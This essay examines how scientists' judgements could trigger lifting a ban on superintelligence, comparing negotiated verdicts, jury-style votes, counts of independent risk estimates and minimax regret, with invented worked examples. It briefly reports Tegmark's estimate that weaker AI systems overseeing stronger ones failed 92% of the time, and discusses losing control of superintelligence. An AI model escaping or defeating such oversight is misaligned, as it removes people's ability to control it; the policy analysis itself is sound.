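By November the committee was raising rates. Popowicz (2026), in *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*, reports an 8–1 vote for an increase to 4%, after an earlier vote in which only three members had wanted a rise. The ninth member, Catherine Mann, wanted an increase twice as large, according to Danske Bank's *Bank of England* (2026), but the tally alone would suggest that she opposed any increase. A vote count without reasons can therefore mislead readers as badly as a negotiated text can.

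The committee shows that a single decision doesn't need a single finding, but it is an imperfect model for lifting a ban. Its members vote on the decision itself, whereas the scientists in the lifting condition would only report on safety. A 5–4 majority is enough to change the rate, but few people would call that a broad consensus. The members can also reverse a mistake at a later meeting, as they effectively did between February and November when an energy shock upset their expectations. The committee's division of roles does transfer well. The government sets the inflation target of 2% and the experts judge how to meet it, so the economists don't have to decide how much inflation the country should put up with.

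### Courts, juries and voting scientists

Juries are the closest to an expert panel of the institutions that Hulme compares with scientific assessments, because they decide the facts and leave the sentence to the judge. Jurors need not give their reasons or have the same ones. In England and Wales, a judge can eventually accept a verdict that ten of the twelve jurors agree on.

The law also sets how sure jurors must be and what happens if they are not. The prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, because the legal system treats convicting an innocent person as worse than freeing a guilty one. Under a ban on superintelligence, the burden of proof would similarly fall on the developers who wanted the ban lifted, and it would stand if they failed to persuade enough experts. But "beyond reasonable doubt" works partly because judges and juries have applied it to many thousands of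 cases. A panel on superintelligence would be deciding its first case, and a mistake might be irreversible.

Guston argues that scientific panels should vote openly. His *On consensus and voting in science* (2006) discusses the National Toxicology Program, an American government body that lists substances as causes of cancer. Much like the lifting condition, listing is a yes-or-no decision that depends on contested evidence. In a passage that Hulme quotes, Guston calls a scientific body less than fully democratic if it hides its disagreements and its members' interests "beneath a cloak of consensus".

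A vote would show how large the minority was, which a negotiated text often conceals, but it would hide differences among scientists who vote the same way. One who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it just under 1% might both vote "safe", although the second estimate is nearly ten thousand times higher. If the panel recorded each scientist's estimate instead, officials could later count how many fell below any given level of risk. They could also avoid the contradictions that arise when a panel votes separately on connected claims.

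### What a single verdict would provide

The case for a single verdict starts from the law's need for a definite trigger. A developer about to train a very large model has to know whether doing so is a crime, and a court has to know whether the ban was in force that day. Six interpretations, each with its own assumptions, would not tell them. A sentence adopted by a designated panel would, but so would a count of appraisers' estimates. A condition such as "at least 32 of 40 appraisers put the risk below 1%" is as definite as any negotiated sentence, and more definite than "broad scientific consensus", which lawyers could argue over for years.

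An agreed verdict would also give governments that distrust one another a common signal, while a map would let each pick the answer it preferred. A treaty could instead provide the signal through a rule based on a count of expert estimates. But the parties would have to agree on the rule and on who appoints the appraisers, and a country that expected to build superintelligence first would bargain hard over both. The argument for a verdict still has some force, because governments have decades of practice at jointly approving scientific texts and hardly any at binding themselves to such a rule.

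A plural report is easy to quote selectively, as defenders of a single verdict can point out, but so was the IPCC's sea-level figure. A panel could limit the problem by printing the result of the decision rule on the first page, so that anyone who quoted one optimist would be contradicting an official result.

The possibility of an irreversible mistake is the most serious consideration. Stirling himself thinks advisers should ask how far people could undo the effects of a technological path if it proved ill-advised. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites an earlier case, the 1945 Trinity test of the first atomic bomb. Some of the scientists feared that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely, and the test went ahead.

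Trinity shows that experts can sometimes settle a question about a catastrophe that has never happened, but physicists could do so because they knew which reaction to calculate. Nobody can yet list the ways people might lose control of a superintelligence. The danger of an irreversible mistake is therefore a reason to demand strong evidence and a large majority. It doesn't support negotiating a text, because a panel that talked its doubters into silence would look more certain than the evidence justified.

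### What a single verdict would cost

In Stirling's experience, single definitive findings are the kind of scientific advice most open to political manipulation. With a single verdict on superintelligence, developers with billions invested could concentrate their pressure on the people drafting it, and a few changed words could decide whether they were allowed to build. Separate appraisals would spread the pressure over more people and leave a record of who changed their estimate, but they wouldn't remove it. If the rule required 32 of 40 appraisers to be satisfied and 31 were, everyone with money at stake would have reason to lobby the other nine.

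In *Institutional Design for Socially Robust Knowledge*, Guston calls the delegation of authority from politicians to scientists arguably the central problem in science policy. The lifting condition delegates a great deal of authority, because "safely" includes a judgement of tolerable risk that scientists have no special authority to make. Even a 1% chance of killing everyone alive means about 80 million expected deaths.

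Max Tegmark, the Statement's best-known advocate, accepts that "safe" means "safe enough". He debated Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had attacked the Statement, on Liron Shapira's podcast (*Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). Tegmark compared approving superintelligence to approving medicines. Companies would measure the benefits and harms, and independent experts would decide whether the product was a "net positive for the American people". The experts would therefore make the value judgement as well as assess the facts. American drug regulators work in roughly this way, but patients can refuse a medicine, and regulators can withdraw it later.

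Tegmark's other example, the law on nuclear reactors, divides the work better because the state sets the acceptable risk and engineers try to meet it. As he described the law, a company must show that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years before it may start building. With about 400 reactors running worldwide, a fleet that only just met this standard would have a meltdown roughly every 25 years. A society might accept that rate because it would survive each accident, yet refuse the same odds of extinction, so officials whom voters can remove have to set the limit.

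### Testing for agreement instead of negotiating it

A third reading of the lifting condition falls between a negotiated verdict and a map with no conclusion. Officials would test whether scientists agree by looking at appraisals that the scientists recorded independently. The legislature, or the parties to a treaty, would first fix the question, the tolerable risk and the decision rule. Each appraiser would then write down an estimate, with its reasons and assumptions, before seeing anyone else's. The appraisers would meet to criticise one another's reasoning, and each would record a second estimate in private. Officials would publish both rounds and apply the decision rule to the second.

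The experts in this process don't have to agree on wording, so none of them can drop a doubt in exchange for better wording elsewhere. The discussion still lets them expose one another's mistakes, which is the main benefit defenders claim for consensus-seeking. In Fuller's terms, the first round tests for accidental consensus, which is harder to fake than a text everyone has signed. The second round can show whether deliberation strengthens or destroys that consensus.

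It is less clear when separate estimates count as agreement. *Lecture 21* (2020), a set of slides on the website of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, tentatively suggests that scientists might have a consensus when they hold similar degrees of belief, even if none of them fully accepts a theory. By that definition, forty experts who all put the chance of catastrophe near 30% have a consensus, but it should not end a ban. The condition for lifting the ban requires agreement that the risk is below some level. Two experts who put the risk at 0.01% and 0.9% hold very different degrees of belief, but they agree that it is below a tolerance of 1%.

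An invented example shows how much depends on the rule. Forty appraisers consider a proposal to build a superintelligence under specified safeguards. Each states the highest chance of catastrophe that she considers reasonable:

| Number of appraisers | Worst-case chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 24 | 0.5% |
| 12 | 5% |
| 4 | 40% |

The median, the middle value when the estimates stand in order, is 0.5%. The mean is (24 × 0.5 + 12 × 5 + 4 × 40) ÷ 40, or 5.8%. Four possible rules give these results:

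| Rule for lifting the ban | With a tolerance of 1% | With a tolerance of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The median must be within the tolerance | Permits | Permits |
| The mean must be within the tolerance | Blocks | Permits |
| At least 80% of appraisers must be within it | Blocks (60% are) | Permits (90% are) |
| Every group must be within it | Blocks | Blocks |

The experts' estimates are the same in every case. With the stricter tolerance, a legislature that chose its rule after reading them could get either answer and present it as scientific. The lowest tolerance that permits lifting is 0.5% under the median, 5% under the 80% rule, 5.8% under the mean and 40% under the last rule. Unless new evidence changed the estimates greatly, the people who set the tolerance and the rule would influence the outcome more than any single expert.

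The rules also differ in how well they capture broad agreement. The median would still be 0.5% if the other 16 appraisers were certain of catastrophe, which would not be a consensus on safety. The mean takes extreme fears into account, which seems right when the outcome is so bad, but it doesn't measure how many people share them. It is also easy to manipulate. The four most pessimistic appraisers already account for more than two-thirds of it. If the tolerance were 10%, they could keep the ban in place by raising their stated figures from 40% to 85%, which would push the mean to 10.3%. Exaggerating would not help them under the 80% rule, because they already count as unsatisfied.

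Requiring every group to be satisfied gives power to whoever draws the groups. Four people can block the lifting of the ban if they count as their own group. If an analyst combined them with the 12 who said 5% and judged the combined group by its median, that median would be 5%, and the four would lose their veto at the higher tolerance.

The 80% rule fits the words "broad scientific consensus" best, although nothing in the Statement supports 80% over 75% or 90%. The rule would also make a refusal informative. At a tolerance of 1%, the proposal falls eight appraisers short of 80%, and those eight would most likely come from the 12 who said 5%. Researchers would learn from those 12 appraisers' written reasons which experiments might change their minds.

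Such a count still has to pass Miller's test of whether agreement reflects knowledge, and it would fail if the 24 optimists disagreed about which safeguard works. Officials could guard against this by asking each appraiser for a second estimate that assumes her favourite safeguard has failed.

The numbers themselves are a weak point. In the debate, Shapira asked Tegmark and Ball for their probability of doom. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at more than 90% if AI remained unregulated, and Ball put his at about 0.01%. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, which republished the recording, adds that Ball later described his figure as made up on the spot, because he didn't consider the concept serious. Written reasons would expose some invented figures, but any probability given for an unprecedented event would still be a guess. A count of 32 out of 40 shows that many informed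 people hold a belief, but governments could give it too much weight because it looks exact.

### A rule that needs no probabilities

Stirling mentions another rule, "minimising regrets", which avoids this weakness because it uses no probabilities. Decision theorists call it minimax regret. Regret is the gap between the outcome of a choice and the best outcome that any choice could have produced in the same circumstances. The rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

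In an invented example, a government compares three policies and considers only two possibilities: that people can control a superintelligence, and that they can't. It scores the outcomes against a ban, which changes nothing and so gets 0:

| | If controllable | If uncontrollable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ban | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Allow one supervised project | 60 | −30 | 40 |
| Lift the ban | 100 | −100 | 100 |

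If superintelligence is controllable, lifting the ban would have been best. Keeping it then has a regret of 100 in lost benefits, and the supervised project has a regret of 40. If superintelligence is uncontrollable, keeping the ban would have been best, and the regret is 30 for the supervised project and 100 for lifting the ban. The project is the best option under the rule because its largest regret is 40, compared with 100 for each of the other options. A government would keep the ban if it looked only at worst cases and lift it if it looked only at best cases.

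The rule's result depends heavily on the scores. If the government thought both bad outcomes ten times worse, at −300 and −1,000, the largest regrets would be 100 for the ban, 300 for the project and 1,000 for lifting, and the rule would then favour the ban. Deciding how much worse extinction is than doing without new medicines requires a value judgement, so this rule too depends on more than science.

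The rule would also make a poor lifting condition on its own. It ignores probabilities, so its result would be the same whether the chance of losing control was one in two or one in a billion. Safety research would not change that result until experts could rule out the uncontrollable case entirely. The rule is more useful for choosing between policies while nobody can estimate the odds, and in the first version of the example it identifies a middle option between keeping and lifting the ban.

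### Silence and veto

Hiding dissent makes early lifting of a ban more likely. If the four appraisers who feared a 40% chance of catastrophe had sat on a drafting committee, they might have settled for a sentence about "residual uncertainties", and ministers would have read that the experts considered the proposal safe. Making dissent visible has the opposite effect when the rule for lifting the ban is demanding. The same four people, a tenth of the panel, could then keep the ban in place for as long as they liked, whereas under the 80% rule it would take nine.

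Many people would accept the second danger to avoid the first, reasoning that a government can lift a ban next year but may be unable to restore one. This is mostly right, but a minority that never changed its mind would make a temporary ban permanent, and the harm would grow each year if superintelligence really could cure diseases. A long ban might also become harder to enforce as computing became cheaper, so that the first superintelligence was built by someone willing to break the law.

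*Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, written by the organisers of a separate appeal for a ban, acknowledges that bans can outlast their justification and gives nuclear power as an example. It still treats a permanent failure to reach confidence as an argument for the ban, because that failure would suggest that the problem was too hard for humanity. This inference is sound if the experts remain doubtful after examining good evidence, but not if the holdouts would have stayed doubtful whatever the evidence showed.

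A decision rule can't reliably separate these cases. Excluding everyone who says no experiment would change their mind could exclude people who are right, since permanent control may be impossible. Requiring a high majority short of unanimity works better, because it lets a few such people state their case without giving them a veto. Repeating the appraisal every year or two would also help. If the same nine people blocked every proposal while the evidence improved, legislators could see it and change the rule openly.

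### What signatories and critics expect

The size of any minority also depends on who is on the panel. Tegmark would exclude people with money at stake, including anyone who works for the developers. A panel could still question company researchers as witnesses without giving them a vote.

Ball worries less about experts than about the other people who would sit on a regulator. He expects democratic politics to fill it with union representatives and other interested parties, who would block a useful model because it displaced jobs. He said he wouldn't support a law that had the Supreme Court vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he wouldn't be particularly concerned about the outcome. He predicted that a good model would pass with no votes against it.

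His example shows how much a question's wording can affect the verdict. "Likely" suggests a chance of more than half, so even the four appraisers who put the worst case at 40% could answer that a catastrophe was unlikely, and the ban would end by unanimous vote. Still, Ball's willingness to accept a narrow vote suggests that he objects less to a verdict than to its covering every harm that might worry anyone. A panel could limit itself to loss of control and mass death, and leave jobs to elected politicians.

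He also doubts that scientists could get the evidence they need. He thinks nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it and testing them under restrictions. A ban would leave that work to one approved group, which might become a dangerous monopoly. Tegmark, discussing research into self-improving AI, pointed to biology, where scientists handle the most dangerous germs only in special laboratories and with prior approval. A similar arrangement could allow tests of components under a ban, but those tests would not show how a complete superintelligence behaves, and several competing groups would be harder to supervise than one.

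Tegmark's proposal came to look less like a ban during the debate. He said a law need not define superintelligence and could instead require companies to show that their systems would not cause specified harms. Ball replied that this was a licensing regime. A licence would make the experts' task easier, because they would judge a particular system and its safeguards rather than superintelligence in general. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and signed the Statement, dislikes the idea of a drug-style regulator for AI but might accept one if nothing better were available. He concedes Ball's point that turning the Statement into workable policy will be difficult. Tegmark maintains that the Statement was deliberately vague and was meant to create the political will for experts and officials to work out the details.

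The signatories don't agree on what would satisfy them. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thinks nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, but he would accept a very low risk. Bengio asks for more. In a comment collected by Hardin, he calls for AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when someone misuses them. The actor Stephen Fry holds that a superintelligence would by definition be beyond human understanding and control. If he is right, no evidence could meet the condition. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described the Statement as an "unequivocal call for a global ban", although Russell had denied that it was a ban in the usual sense.

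Some opponents of a ban are equally unlikely to change their minds. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) rejects any ban on philosophical grounds, since its author regards creating superintelligent "mind children" as humanity's cosmic duty. People with such convictions could still estimate a risk honestly, so a panel should ask its members how likely a catastrophe is rather than whether to lift the ban. Neither Fry's side nor opponents like the Mindplex author would change their answer to the second question, whatever the laboratories found.

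People who think evidence matters disagree about whether scientists could ever satisfy the condition. Tegmark told Shapira that he and three students had tried to calculate how often a popular method of control, in which weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones, would fail. In their most optimistic scenario it failed 92% of the time, far above a tolerance of 1% or even 10%. Yet Tegmark also spoke of building superintelligence safely in 20 years instead of hastily in three, so he evidently thinks scientists could one day satisfy the condition. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post doubted it, asking whether any technology from fire to mobile phones had ever passed such a test. However, the commenter was mainly thinking of public acceptance, and people adopted most of those technologies without first asking scientists to agree that they were safe.

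### The reading that survives

A count of separate appraisals can trigger a law just as definitely as a negotiated verdict can, and it reveals doubt better, so lifting a ban does not require a negotiated verdict. However, letting ministers read a plural map and use their own judgement would defeat the purpose of the lifting condition. A government under pressure from developers could always find one reasonable interpretation that favoured lifting, and other countries could not tell whether it had cheated.

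The middle reading avoids both problems. Politicians decide in advance how much risk is tolerable and how large a majority of scientists must put the risk below that limit, with the bar set high. The scientists record their estimates independently, and the ban can't end unless the required majority is reached. The result is still a kind of collective statement, and a strict critic could say it is effectively a single verdict. But it shows what the scientists believe and where they differ, so Stirling's main objection doesn't apply.

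The Statement's supporters would also have to be more specific than they have been so far. Mowshowitz, Bengio and Fry could sign the same sentence because it contains no number, but a treaty would need one. Governments would have to agree on that number before they knew whose superintelligence it would permit.
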